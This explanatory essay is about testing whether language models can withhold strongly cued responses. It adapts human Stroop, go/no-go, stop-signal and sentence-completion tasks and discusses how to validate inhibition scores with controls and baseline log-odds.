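# Testing whether language models can withhold a strongly cued response: adapting Stroop, go/no-go and stop-signal tasks

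## Human inhibition tasks and how a language model answers them

In psychology, inhibition means holding back a prepotent response because an instruction or a goal requires it. A prepotent response is the one a stimulus most strongly calls up through habit, training or recent repetition, such as reading a printed word or pressing a key again after pressing it twenty times in a row. Psychologists measure inhibition with short, repetitive tasks that cue a strong response and require people to withhold it or give a different one. They still dispute whether inhibition is a distinct mental process. Researchers now give versions of these tasks to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

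### The tasks

In a Stroop trial, a person sees the word RED printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. The correct answer is "blue", but "red" is strongly cued because literate adults have read words all their lives and have seldom had reason to name the ink. The task is named after the American psychologist J. Ridley Stroop, who timed 100 students as they named colours aloud in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (Stroop, 1935). They took 63.3 seconds on average to name the colours of 100 solid squares and 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 conflicting colour words, an increase of 74 percent. When 70 undergraduates read the words instead, conflicting ink slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per 100 words, which was not a reliable difference. Stroop attributed this asymmetry to the habit of reading. Practice weakened the effect, and over a series of daily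 sittings students cut their time for naming the ink of conflicting words by about a third.

Earlier experimenters had mostly trained a habit in the laboratory and then changed the rule. Stroop used a habit that people already had, reading, and printed color names in ink of a conflicting color.

Stroop timed whole sheets with a stopwatch and added a penalty for each error the student left uncorrected. Experimenters now usually score the speed and accuracy of single trials and classify the trials by type. On a congruent trial, the irrelevant cue agrees with the correct answer (RED in red ink), on an incongruent trial it conflicts with it (RED in blue ink), and on a neutral trial it suggests no answer (a coloured square). The interference effect is the loss in accuracy or speed on incongruent trials compared with congruent or neutral ones. Stroop's sheets contained no congruent words, so the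 47 extra seconds are measured against neutral squares.

The flanker task, which dates from 1974, produces a similar conflict without relying on reading. In the original version, people pushed a lever one way if the middle letter of a display was H or K, and the other way if it was S or C, while ignoring the letters beside it. They took longer to respond to an H between two S's than to an H beside letters that called for the same push, and the delay grew as the letters moved closer together. The wrong response is strong because people cannot help processing the nearby letters, which the instructions have tied to the opposite push. Many later versions use a row of arrows. The score is again an interference effect.

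In a go/no-go task, the inhibition error is responding when no response is called for. *Disentangling common and specific neural subprocesses of response inhibition* (Sebastian, Pohl and colleagues, 2013) used a typical version. Consonants appeared one per second, and people pressed a button for every letter except X, which made up about 29 percent of the letters. People don't already have a habit of pressing a button for consonants, so the task builds one with frequent go letters and a quick pace. The *Go/No-Go Task* entry in the HED Task Catalog, a reference list of psychological experiments, gives 70 to 80 percent go trials as the usual range.

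The main score is the rate of commission errors, or false alarms, which are presses on no-go trials. Experimenters also count omissions, which are go trials without a press, because someone who never pressed would make no commission errors. Many also calculate d′ (d-prime), a measure of how well responses separate go from no-go trials.

Accounts of the go/no-go task's origin differ. The catalogue cites the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders, who published on the speed of mental processes in 1868. Hanover College's *Reaction Time*, a set of teaching notes, describes his "c reaction" procedure, which presented several stimuli but called for a response to only one. Donders subtracted one kind of reaction time from another to time the steps between seeing and acting. Lancaster University's *Go/no go test*, a glossary entry, instead credits the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria and describes a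 task in which people first form a habitual response to a light and then suppress it on selected trials. Donders and Luria may well be credited with different things, since responding to some stimuli and ignoring others does not by itself make the response prepotent.

*A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a stop-signal task in which a green arrow appears and the person presses the matching left or right key. On a quarter of trials, the letters XX replace the arrow a fraction of a second later, and the person must try not to press. The interval between the arrow and the XX is called the stop-signal delay, and the longer it is, the harder it is to stop. The response is strong partly because most trials require it and the instructions tell people to answer fast and not wait for the signal, but mainly because people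 have already begun to prepare it when the signal comes.

When a person successfully stops, there is no response to time, so experimenters have to estimate the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT), the time a person needs to cancel a response already under way. They estimate it from a model in which a "go" process and a "stop" process race each other. *On the ability to inhibit thought and action* (2014) credits the widely used form of that model to Logan and Cowan (1984). The task is older than that. Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026), in *Has stopping stopped making sense?*, cite experiments by Vince and by Lappin and Eriksen among the early work on stopping.

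### Withholding, cancelling and choosing

Go/no-go, stop-signal and Stroop tasks are all called inhibition tasks, but they require different things. In the go/no-go task, a person must not start an action when an X appears among consonants. In the stop-signal task, the person must cancel an action already under way when XX follows an arrow. Psychologists call these action restraint and action cancellation, and group them as response inhibition, which means not acting at all. In the Stroop task, a person who sees the word RED in blue ink must name the ink color, and staying silent fails the trial. This is interference control, which means giving the instructed response although the stimulus also cues a different one.

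Sebastian and colleagues built a single task in which very little on the screen needs to change. A white ellipse surrounds a cross. An arrow appears inside the ellipse, to the left or right of the cross, and the person presses the button on the side the arrow points to.

- If a right-pointing arrow appears in the left half, its position suggests one button and its direction the other. The person has to choose.
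- If the ellipse turns blue at the same moment as the arrow appears, the person has to withhold the press.
- If the ellipse turns blue a little after the arrow, the person has to cancel a press that may already be on its way.

The blue ellipse gives the same instruction in the last two cases, and only its timing differs. Littman and Takács (2017), in *Do all inhibitions act alike?*, also treat when the signal arrives as the core difference between go/no-go and stop-signal tasks.

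The action is sometimes physically under way before it is stopped. Weber and colleagues describe recordings from the muscles that move the finger. On some successful stop trials, the muscle becomes active and then goes quiet before the button moves. In healthy young adults, the activity typically begins to fall about 160 milliseconds after the stop signal.

It is less clear whether restraint and cancellation draw on one ability. When Sebastian and colleagues scanned people's brains during the combined task, choosing, withholding and cancelling all activated a common set of regions, but to different degrees. Littman and Takács showed 54 young adults disturbing pictures before some trials. The pictures improved stopping but generally did not affect go/no-go errors, which suggests two mechanisms. However, Weber and colleagues cite statistical analyses of many tasks in which go/no-go and stop-signal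 scores load strongly on a single factor, meaning that one underlying quantity explains much of what the scores share. *Left inferior frontal gyrus is critical for response inhibition* also describes an earlier experiment with children, in which scores on a withholding version and a cancelling version were correlated in those without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

The border also depends on the details of the task. According to one proposal that Weber and colleagues discuss, a go/no-go task requires cancellation only when no-go trials are rare and the pace is fast. When the letters appear more slowly, a person has time to identify the X before preparing a press.

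### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. For a Stroop item, the prompt could describe the word and its ink and ask for the ink colour. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions.

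To write a reply, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, as the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains. For the Stroop item, both "blue" and "red" receive some probability. Which one appears depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Real Python explains that the software divides each token's raw score, z, by the temperature, T, before converting the scores into probabilities. A token's probability is therefore proportional to exp(z/T).

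Temperature matters for any test that counts errors, because it changes the error rate without changing the model's underlying leaning towards the wrong answer. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the correct answer, "blue", a probability of 80 percent and "red" 20 percent, odds of four to one. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to sixteen to one, and the error rate drops to about 6 percent. Raising it to 2 takes the square root of the original odds, and the error rate rises to 33 percent. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token and, in principle, never errs on this item.

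Experimenters cannot always set the temperature. Real Python says that some recent reasoning models, including those Anthropic has released since Claude Opus 4.6, reject any value but the default. Anthropic also warns that identical prompts can produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

Most models that researchers test receive the whole prompt before they produce the first token of their reply. This makes little difference for a Stroop item, since a person also sees the word and ink together. It matters a great deal for the stop-signal task, because a model given the arrow and the XX in one prompt has the stop signal before it begins to answer, however long a delay the prompt describes. Earlier trials affect the answer only if their text is still in the context window, the text the model can use when it writes. If each letter of a go/no-go task is sent in a new conversation, the model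 has no preceding run of go trials to influence its answer.

Before its final answer, a reasoning model writes intermediate text, often hidden from the user, in which it can restate the rule, identify the trap and check a candidate answer. A person naming ink colours against the clock has no such opportunity. The model may therefore answer correctly whether or not "red" was its most likely first token, and an experimenter cannot tell which was the case from the final answer alone. Experimenters also cannot always set how much of this text the model writes. For Claude Opus 4.7, the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists only an "adaptive" reasoning mode and notes that the service ignores requests for a token limit.

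### Where people and models do not match

A language model has no natural reaction time. According to Anthropic's definition of latency, the delay before a reply depends on the model's size, the hardware, the network and the complexity of the prompt. A slow answer is therefore not evidence that two responses were in conflict.

A chat model also normally produces some text for every prompt, whereas the correct response for a person who sees an X is to do nothing.

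Finally, a model's strong responses come from its training text, its later training and whatever the prompt has just repeated, so they may not be the habits that a task's designers counted on in people. Some human habits do carry over. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tested small models on prompts that override a word's ordinary meaning, for instance through a glossary or the rules of a game. The ordinary meaning still interfered in most cases, and in 92 percent of cases where the new meaning was arbitrary. But a habit can be much stronger or weaker in models than in people. *CogBattery* (2026) gave models text versions of psychological tasks and compared their results with people's. Models answered with the printed word on 37.6 percent of incongruent Stroop trials, while people did so on 4.2 percent. On go/no-go, the nine largest models, with at least 27 billion parameters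 (the numbers adjusted in training), made no false alarms, while people made them on 21.4 percent of no-go trials. The text version lacked the time pressure and repeated movement that make pressing a habit.

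## Deciding what an inhibition score should mean

A tester could use a Stroop score like those in *CogBattery* to support any of these claims, which run from the easiest to establish to the hardest:

- The model follows, or fails to follow, this instruction on these items.
- It follows instructions against its habits in general.
- It has an ability comparable to human inhibition.
- It has a mechanism that suppresses the prepotent response.

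The tester should pick the claim first, because it determines which controls the test needs. Testers of language models often skip this step. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, for construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is named after. About 78 percent of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53 percent of the benchmarks came with any evidence of validity. Where people disagree about a term, as they do about inhibition, Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what does not count. A Stroop tester might state in advance that mistaking blue ink for green is not a failure of inhibition.

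### What each claim requires

Even the narrow claim that a model follows one instruction on one set of items requires enough items, a working scoring method and an estimate of uncertainty. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The tester should also vary the wording. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* measured how much a word's familiar meaning reduces the odds of a newly assigned one. The average reduction was about 23-fold when the prompt presented the new meaning as the rule of a game and about 6-fold when it presented it as a technical convention.

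A claim about habits in general needs tests of several kinds of habit, such as reading a word, repeating a frequent response and giving a word its usual meaning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria for such a claim and traces them to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Scores on different tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is a particular concern here because a more capable model tends to score higher on almost everything, so its Stroop and go/no-go scores could rise together even if the two tasks had no inhibition in common.

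One remedy is to subtract the score on a matched item that doesn't cue the habit. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* used prompts that define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The instructed answer is "forest" and the habitual one is "hospital". In the neutral version, "class" replaces "doctor" and everything else stays the same. The score is the gap in log-probability (the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a piece of text) between "forest" and "hospital". For one small model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, "forest" led by 16.8 in the neutral version and by 8.0 in the "doctor" version. The habit therefore cut the lead by about half, but the model still favoured "forest", so counting errors would have missed the effect.

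Similar scores are not enough to compare models with people. Models face no time pressure, and those in *CogBattery* also had a lower baseline. They were right on 92.6 percent of congruent Stroop trials and 55.5 percent of incongruent ones, against 97.6 and 92.5 percent for people. A low baseline can make interference look smaller, because a model that fails the congruent trials has little accuracy left to lose on the incongruent ones. On the flanker task, the models' interference reliably exceeded the human figure only among the 18 models that passed a minimum standard on congruent trials.

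A high score can also reflect overall skill rather than control. In *The Meaning of Attention Control*, Oberauer (2024) imagines three people whose rates of taking in information can be estimated separately for the ink and the word. Anna's rates are 2 for the ink and 1 for the word, Ben's are 2 and 0.5, and Carla's are 3 and 1.5. Ben has better control than Anna because his ratio of ink to word is 4 and hers is 2. Carla will be quicker and more accurate than Anna when there is nothing to ignore, but her ratio is also 2, so her control is no better. Similarly, a large model may beat a small one on incongruent trials because it is more capable overall.

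The claim that a model has an ability comparable to people's would be more persuasive if the same changes to the task helped or hurt both. Oberauer notes, for example, that a colour word that is never one of the ink colours, such as PINK in a test with no pink ink, causes people only about half the usual interference. A model with a comparable ability should show a similar drop.

To make a claim about mechanism, a tester has to look inside the model, because different processes can produce the same errors. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, examined this with the n-back task, a memory test in which letters appear one at a time and the person or model reports whether each matches the letter n positions earlier. Both people and models tend to wrongly answer "match" when the current letter appeared at a nearby position. A model might do so because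 it looks up the wrong position, or because it looks up the right one but other letters interfere with the decision. To find out which, Gong altered the internal processing of 15 models. Sharpening the lookup typically raised d′ by only 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of the other letters raised it by 0.60, so the second explanation fits much better. Because Gong did the erasing, the result does not show that the models can suppress interference themselves.

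### Suppressing the habit or strengthening the goal

The word "inhibition" suggests that something suppresses the habitual response, but psychologists have not always interpreted the Stroop effect that way. According to *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception*, they treated it as a matter of learning until about 1964, then as a measure of attention, and from around the turn of the century as a measure of conflict and control.

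Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, explained the Stroop effect without assuming that the word is suppressed. They simulated it with a connectionist model, in which simple units pass activation to one another along connections that strengthen with training. One pathway to the response runs from the printed word and another from the ink colour. The word pathway is stronger because it has been trained more. When the task is to name the ink colour, attention acts as an extra input that makes the units of the colour pathway more responsive. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing The Stroop Model* calls this "excitatory support" for the weaker pathway. Cohen and colleagues added that, on this view, attention need not be a distinct component of the system.

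Suppose RED in blue ink gives "red" a raw score of 3 and "blue" a raw score of 2. If the instruction adds 2 to "blue", "blue" wins by 4 to 3. If the instruction instead takes 2 away from "red", "blue" wins by 2 to 1. In a language model, the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their raw scores. That difference is 1 in both cases, so at temperature 1 the model favours "blue" by about 2.7 to 1 either way. How often the model picks "blue" over "red" therefore can't show whether the instruction strengthened "blue" or weakened "red".

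Two experiments that Cohen and colleagues discuss support the idea of competing pathways. Glaser and Glaser found that a patch of colour did not interfere with reading a word even when it appeared 400 milliseconds earlier, which suggests that words don't interfere with colour naming simply because people process them faster. MacLeod and Dunbar taught people to call arbitrary shapes by colour names. At first, the ink colour interfered with naming the shapes, and the shapes had no effect on naming the ink. After 20 days of practice, the pattern had reversed. Whether colour naming looked automatic or effortful therefore depended on how well practised the competing task was. This is what one would expect if interference depends on the relative strength of two pathways, so a tester who calls a response prepotent needs to say what it competes with.

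Colin MacLeod and colleagues made a broader case against inhibition in a 2003 chapter, *In Opposition to Inhibition*. They argued that psychologists often observe interference and treat it as inhibition, even though inhibition is only one possible explanation for it.

The case for active suppression is stronger for stopping tasks than for the Stroop task. A person who must withhold a key press has no observable rival response to strengthen. The muscle recordings that Weber and colleagues describe also suggest that something interrupts a movement already in progress.

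Oberauer disputes that this requires a special power, arguing that controlling attention means giving priority to whatever is relevant to the current goal. On this account, the goal drives a single competition that both strengthens the relevant item and weakens its rivals. Stopping is then another response that a person prepares and selects, and a major limit on it is how quickly the person notices the stop signal. This is a good argument against a separate *ability* to inhibit, but it doesn't refute the evidence from muscle recordings, because selecting "stop" still has to cancel the movement somehow.

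Language models contain components that influence an answer by lowering a wrong token's score instead of raising the right one's, an effect called "copy suppression" in earlier research cited by *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*. Whether such components explain performance on a Stroop test is a separate question, and lowering the habitual answer's score may not be enough. The same study tested five small models on prompts that redefined a word as its opposite, such as "small means big". Copying internal activity from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at three words restored nearly all of the instructed answer's lost lead. The experiment then kept two of those copies but took the third, at the word giving the new meaning, from an unrelated item. The habitual answer's score fell even more than before, but the instructed answer's score also collapsed, and the lead did not recover.

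That collapse may have occurred partly because the unrelated items usually had a different instructed answer. Even so, a drop in the habitual answer is poor evidence of successful control if the instructed answer drops too. For a tester who has only a model's replies, it is safer to use "inhibition" to describe only the behaviour, without implying that anything inside the model suppresses the habitual response.

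### Why a trial can fail

Even a claim about behaviour requires ruling out other reasons for a wrong answer. The table uses a Stroop test in which the model is given images of coloured words and has to name the ink colour.

| Possible reason for the error | Control condition | Result that points to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not understand the instruction | Meaningless words, such as BLICK in blue ink | It answers "blick" |
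| It lost the instruction over a long context | The same items early and late, with the instruction repeated before some of the late ones | Errors come late, and repeating the instruction removes them |
| It did not perceive the stimulus | Coloured squares or rows of Xs, in lists of the same length | It names the wrong colours |
| It misread the answer format | Neutral items in the same format, and a direct comparison of the probabilities of the possible answers | Neutral items fail too, or the correct answer is the more probable one but the reply is scored as wrong |
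| It did not override the habit | Incongruent items against neutral ones, once the other controls are in order | Errors appear mainly under conflict and mostly consist of the printed word |

The prompt itself can cause misunderstanding. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models with the question "What color is the word in this image?", which is deliberately ambiguous because it could refer to the ink or to the colour that the word names. A model that answers "red" when shown RED in blue ink may have interpreted the question reasonably. In one of the models, interference persisted when the prompt changed, but its size depended on how specific the wording was.

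In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) found a clearer case of misunderstanding. An earlier study had given GPT-3.5 the n-back task, found that its performance dropped sharply between 1-back and 3-back, and concluded that its working memory was limited to about three items, much like people's. Hu and Lewis gave the same letter sequences to a range of models and compared the probabilities of answers that would be right under different rules. Even with 2-back instructions and a full worked example, the weakest model they analysed, Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, assigned the highest probability to the 1-back answers. They then gave it short practice sequences with corrections, and in ten attempts it never got two in a row right. If a person did this, we would conclude that they had misunderstood the task and wouldn't treat their score as a measure of memory.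 The best model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, favoured the 2-back answers when given only the instructions.

Some low scores pass this check. When Gong applied it to newer n-back results, a different rule fitted the answers best in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models on 4-back or harder.

The Stroop task poses an extra difficulty, because a model may answer "red" when RED appears in another colour either because it has misinterpreted the task as word reading or because it has failed to suppress the word. Including meaningless words helps to separate these explanations. A model that has misinterpreted the task will read BLICK as readily as RED, while a model with a strong habit of producing familiar colour words should make fewer errors on BLICK.

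A model can also start with the right rule and then stop following it. Gemma 2 27B Instruct began Hu and Lewis's 2-back sequences correctly, but about halfway through the 24 letters its answers fitted 1-back better than 2-back. To test whether the model's own mistakes were responsible, Hu and Lewis wrote 1-back answers into its earlier replies. The more they inserted, the more often the model gave 1-back answers afterward. Gong kept models from building on their own errors by filling in the correct answer to every earlier letter. A Stroop tester can do the same with long lists, and can also put unrelated text as long as the list between the instruction and a single item to test whether distance alone makes the model stop following the rule.

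Whether a lost instruction counts as a failure of inhibition depends on how inhibition is defined. Oberauer holds that losing information from working memory is not in itself a failure of attention control. The psychologist Suketu Patel treats holding on to the goal as part of what the Stroop task tests. Patel and colleagues found that models stopped naming ink colours on long lists of conflicting words. In an interview for *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026), Patel points out that the same models were almost perfect on rows of coloured Xs. Poor colour perception is therefore an unlikely explanation. The result is weaker evidence that the models still had the instruction, since a row of Xs contains no real word to read instead.

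About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required a specific output format, which can itself be hard for a model to follow. They recommend testing format-following separately and allowing retries.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much such extra demands affect test results. The idea comes from child psychology, where a child may fail a test of something they know because the question is confusing. Hu and Frank gave 13 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, easier and harder versions of the same tests. In one comparison, the harder version required the model to write the answer, while the easier version measured which of several given answers the model assigned the highest probability. Models generally did better on the easier versions, and the advantage tended to be greater for smaller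 models. A hard format can therefore make a small model look further behind larger ones than it is.

One of their tests comes close to measuring inhibition. A chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive answer for the coat's price is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. In this test, the advantage of the easier format did not vary with model size to a statistically significant degree. The larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answer. The small ones slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one, but much preferred atypical answers to both. They had probably never acquired the intuition, so they had nothing to override. A tester who compared only $1.50 with $3 would still have credited them with inhibition.

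Once other explanations have been ruled out, the types of error a model makes are informative. In *CogBattery*, models erred on 44.5 percent of incongruent Stroop trials and gave the printed word, the error the test is designed to provoke, on 37.6 percent. This error made up roughly 85 percent of the models' errors, compared with about 56 percent of people's.

### Reasoning steps and code

A model that can reason in writing or run code can avoid the conflict. Patel told Dolan that some models occasionally wrote code to solve the Stroop task, and tended to solve it perfectly when they did. Patel does not count this as success because "any strategy that avoids suppressing prepotent word reading defeats the purpose". People can also cheat by blurring their vision until the word is illegible, and a psychologist would discard their answers even though they were correct.

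The opposing view is that evaluators should let a deployed system use the tools it normally has. If a company's assistant must follow an unusual filing rule, the company cares whether the files end up in the right place, not whether the assistant overrode a habit or wrote a script. Mathematics benchmarks raise a similar issue. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", which introduced the GSM8K set of school word problems, gave its model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not obscure how well it reasoned. The same calculator would invalidate a test of arithmetic. Whether a model may use code in a Stroop test likewise depends on what the score is meant to measure.

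Patel puts written reasoning in the same category as code, which is harder to defend. Code that measures the colour of pixels never processes the word. A model that first writes "I must name the ink, not the word" still has the word in its input, and has added text that supports the instructed answer. This text resembles the extra input in the model of Cohen and colleagues, and people also remind themselves of rules. Other written steps do change the task. When Hu and Lewis had models recite the most recent letters before each n-back answer, accuracy improved markedly, even in the weakest models. They reported these results only for comparison, because a person would not have had time to recite the letters.

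Patel argues more broadly that language models lack a mechanism that inhibits a habit outright, and that their attention can impose only a "soft constraint" on it. But Cohen and colleagues simulate human control as a soft constraint too, an extra push to one of two competing pathways. If they are right, a collapse on long lists suggests that the model's push is too weak or does not last, and doesn't show that the model lacks a component people have.

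Patel's restriction makes sense for comparing models with people or making a claim about mechanism, and the tester should then rule out code and keep written reasoning to a minimum. To test whether a model follows an instruction, on particular items or against habits in general, the tester should allow whatever the deployed system will have, with the same settings. A tester interested in both kinds of claim can run the same items under each set of conditions and report the scores separately. If the tester cannot switch off hidden reasoning, the scores can support only the claims about following instructions.

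## Giving the model a response it has to hold back

A task can be set up like an inhibition test and still give the model no strong response to hold back. Zhang, Qiu and Zhao, in *Boundaries of executive functions in large language models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o blocks of 50 X's and 50 Y's. The model had to report pressing a key for X and not pressing for Y, and the letters swapped roles halfway through the task. Ordinary text doesn't link X with pressing a key. Most go/no-go tasks make pressing the usual response by including more go trials, but here the two letters were equally common. The model may have had a weak habit of following the original rule after the swap, but a perfect score would still mainly show that GPT-4o can apply a simple rule. Errors would also be hard to interpret, because the prompt asked the model to imitate human hesitation and mistakes.

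Stroop could assume that his students would read words out of habit. Researchers testing a language model have to show that the model has a habitual response to the items they use before they treat a correct answer as evidence of inhibition.

### Checking for a prepotent response

The check is to run each item without the instruction and see what the model answers. In the invented item "Finish this proverb, but end it with the word 'train': The early bird catches the", the cued answer is "worm" and the instructed one is "train". Suppose that without the clause about "train" the model gives "worm" a probability of 0.90 and "train" 0.01. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, are ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50. A positive value means that the cued answer is more likely. With the clause restored, "worm" has a probability of 0.20 and "train" 0.75, so the log-odds are ln(0.20/0.75)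 = −1.32. The instruction has lowered the log-odds by 4.50 + 1.32 = 5.82.

The table compares this model, A, with two other invented models.

| Model | "Worm" and "train" without the instruction | Log-odds | "Worm" and "train" with the instruction | Log-odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 and 0.01 | 4.50 | 0.20 and 0.75 | −1.32 | 5.82 |
| B | 0.30 and 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 and 0.75 | −1.32 | 1.50 |
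| C | 0.99 and 0.001 | 6.90 | 0.72 and 0.245 | 1.08 | 5.82 |

At temperature 1, A and B both answer "train" 75 percent of the time, so they get the same accuracy score. But B was almost as likely to say "train" as "worm" before the instruction, so the item hardly tests its inhibition. The instruction shifted C's log-odds as much as A's, but C started with a stronger habit of saying "worm", so it answers correctly only about a quarter of the time. Reporting the starting log-odds as well as the final ones shows these differences.

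The shift can mislead too. Some of it may come from "train" appearing in the prompt, which could make the word more likely even if the prompt didn't ask for it. Subtracting the shift on a matched neutral item, such as the same instruction followed by "The old woman noticed the", helps with this problem. The shift is also sensitive to tiny probabilities. If A had started with "train" at 0.001 instead of 0.01, its shift would have been 8.12, even though "worm" would have been no more likely.

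When a service does not reveal probabilities, the tester can sample many answers at temperature 1 and count them. This is enough to show whether "worm" is the usual answer, but estimating a probability as small as 0.01 with any precision takes thousands of samples.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) ran a check of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,500 prompts that call for a single word, such as "The capital of France is ___". The instruction forbade the expected word without naming a replacement, so Rana measured the word's probability without the ban (P0) and with it (P1). Both probabilities included different capitalisations of "Paris" but not longer words such as "Parisian".

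Rana then drew 16 answers per prompt with the ban in place. The forbidden word appeared in 5 percent of answers when P0 was below 0.2 and in 44 percent when P0 was 0.8 or higher. The fitted curve gives a violation rate of 1/(1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P0)), or about 17 percent at a P0 of 0.5. Individual prompts varied widely around this curve, so P0 predicts the average violation rate across many prompts much better than the rate for any one prompt.

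Two testers could therefore report error rates of 5 and 44 percent for the same model and instruction just by choosing different items. A tester who wants items of graded strength also has to search for them, because P0 is seldom intermediate. Rana measured P0 for 3,846 candidates and tried to fill five ranges equally, but the three middle ranges ended up with 146 to 282 prompts each, while the lowest and highest ranges each had more than 900.

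It is better to compare models on the same items and use each model's P0 to interpret its score. If each model were tested only on the items where it shows a strong habit, the models would take different tests.

### Habits from training

The best-known tests of a trained habit come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, including Memo Trap, which has 936 items built mostly on familiar phrases. In a typical item, the model has to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", and the prompt supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model is correct if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", so random guessing would be right half the time. People had no trouble with a sample of the items.

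In most families of models, accuracy on Memo Trap fell steadily as the models grew. GPT-4, one of the newest models in the comparison, scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. In Resisting Correction, another winner, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the mistake more often. Accuracy fell even more steeply with size in two families that had been further trained as assistants, which is surprising because that training is supposed to make models better at following instructions.

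McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. But the small models may have had no habitual response to hold back, as in Hu and Frank's chair-and-coat puzzle. The contest's scoring can't separate the two explanations, because it compares the endings only when the instruction is present. Testing "Absence makes the heart grow" without the instruction would have shown how strongly each model favoured "fonder".

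*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that accuracy on six of the contest's eleven tasks fell and then rose again as models got larger. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made every declining trend flat or U-shaped. McKenzie and colleagues report that accuracy on Memo Trap in PaLM, a family of Google models, rose slightly at the largest size but stayed below chance.

These results are now old and do not predict how a current model would do. But reasoning before answering has not simply eliminated the underlying problem. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer.

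*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) shows how to measure the habit item by item. It tested nine models on well-known riddles and on altered versions to which the familiar answer no longer applies. To find out which riddles the models had memorised, it gave them the first 40 percent of each riddle's words and compared their continuations with the original text. Models that reproduced more riddles almost word for word were more accurate on the originals. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of answering correctly were 43 percent higher on the original and 24 percent lower on the altered version. This is good evidence that memorised text caused many of the errors, and the method needs only the model's replies.

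A tester can vary the strength of a trained habit by choosing famous or obscure quotations, or by cutting them off earlier. "Absence makes" leaves more endings open than "Absence makes the heart grow". Small changes in wording can also weaken the habit by accident. "Absence causes hearts to become" may no longer prompt "fonder" at all, so the tester should run the check on the exact text of the test item rather than on the original quotation.

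The test works only if the model has memorised the original quotation but not the altered version. The Memo Trap items have been public for years, so a model trained on them may produce "heavy" from memory. Newly altered quotations avoid this. The instruction also has to rule out accidental compliance. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model might begin with the memorised word and continue to a new ending. For example, "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy" contains the memorised word but still ends in "heavy". Asking for exactly one word prevents this.

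Some trained habits come from the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 items in Chinese and English with instructions that go against those habits, such as requests for unconventional formatting. Some of the 15 models tested ranked lower on it than on IFEval, a standard test of ordinary instructions. That suggests the two tests measure somewhat different things, but their items also differ in ways unrelated to habit. A better comparison would make the same request twice, once asking for the usual format and once for the unusual one.

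The Hayling Sentence Completion Test, which clinicians use with patients who may have frontal lobe damage, relies on a similar habit. In the first section, people complete 15 sentences sensibly, for example by ending "The captain stayed with the sinking" with "ship". In the second, they must end 15 sentences with an unrelated word, such as "table". A sensible ending in the second section is a Category A error, and a loosely related word is a Category B error. The test is a natural candidate for testing models because its first section shows whether a person produces the obvious ending when nothing forbids it.

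Loconte, Orrù and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools*, gave the Italian version to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The prompt included one example, which in English reads "London was a city very ___" with the answer "banana". GPT-3.5 made four Category A errors, which put it below the 5th percentile for adults in their thirties, a score a clinician would call impaired. It also made three Category B errors, about average for people. The other three models made no Category A errors and five to seven Category B errors, in the low part of the normal range.

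Loconte and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 scored "impaired" mainly because it repeated words it had already used for earlier sentences. This failure to vary its answers is not good evidence of weak inhibition, and a tester should count it separately from completing "The captain stayed with the sinking" with "ship".

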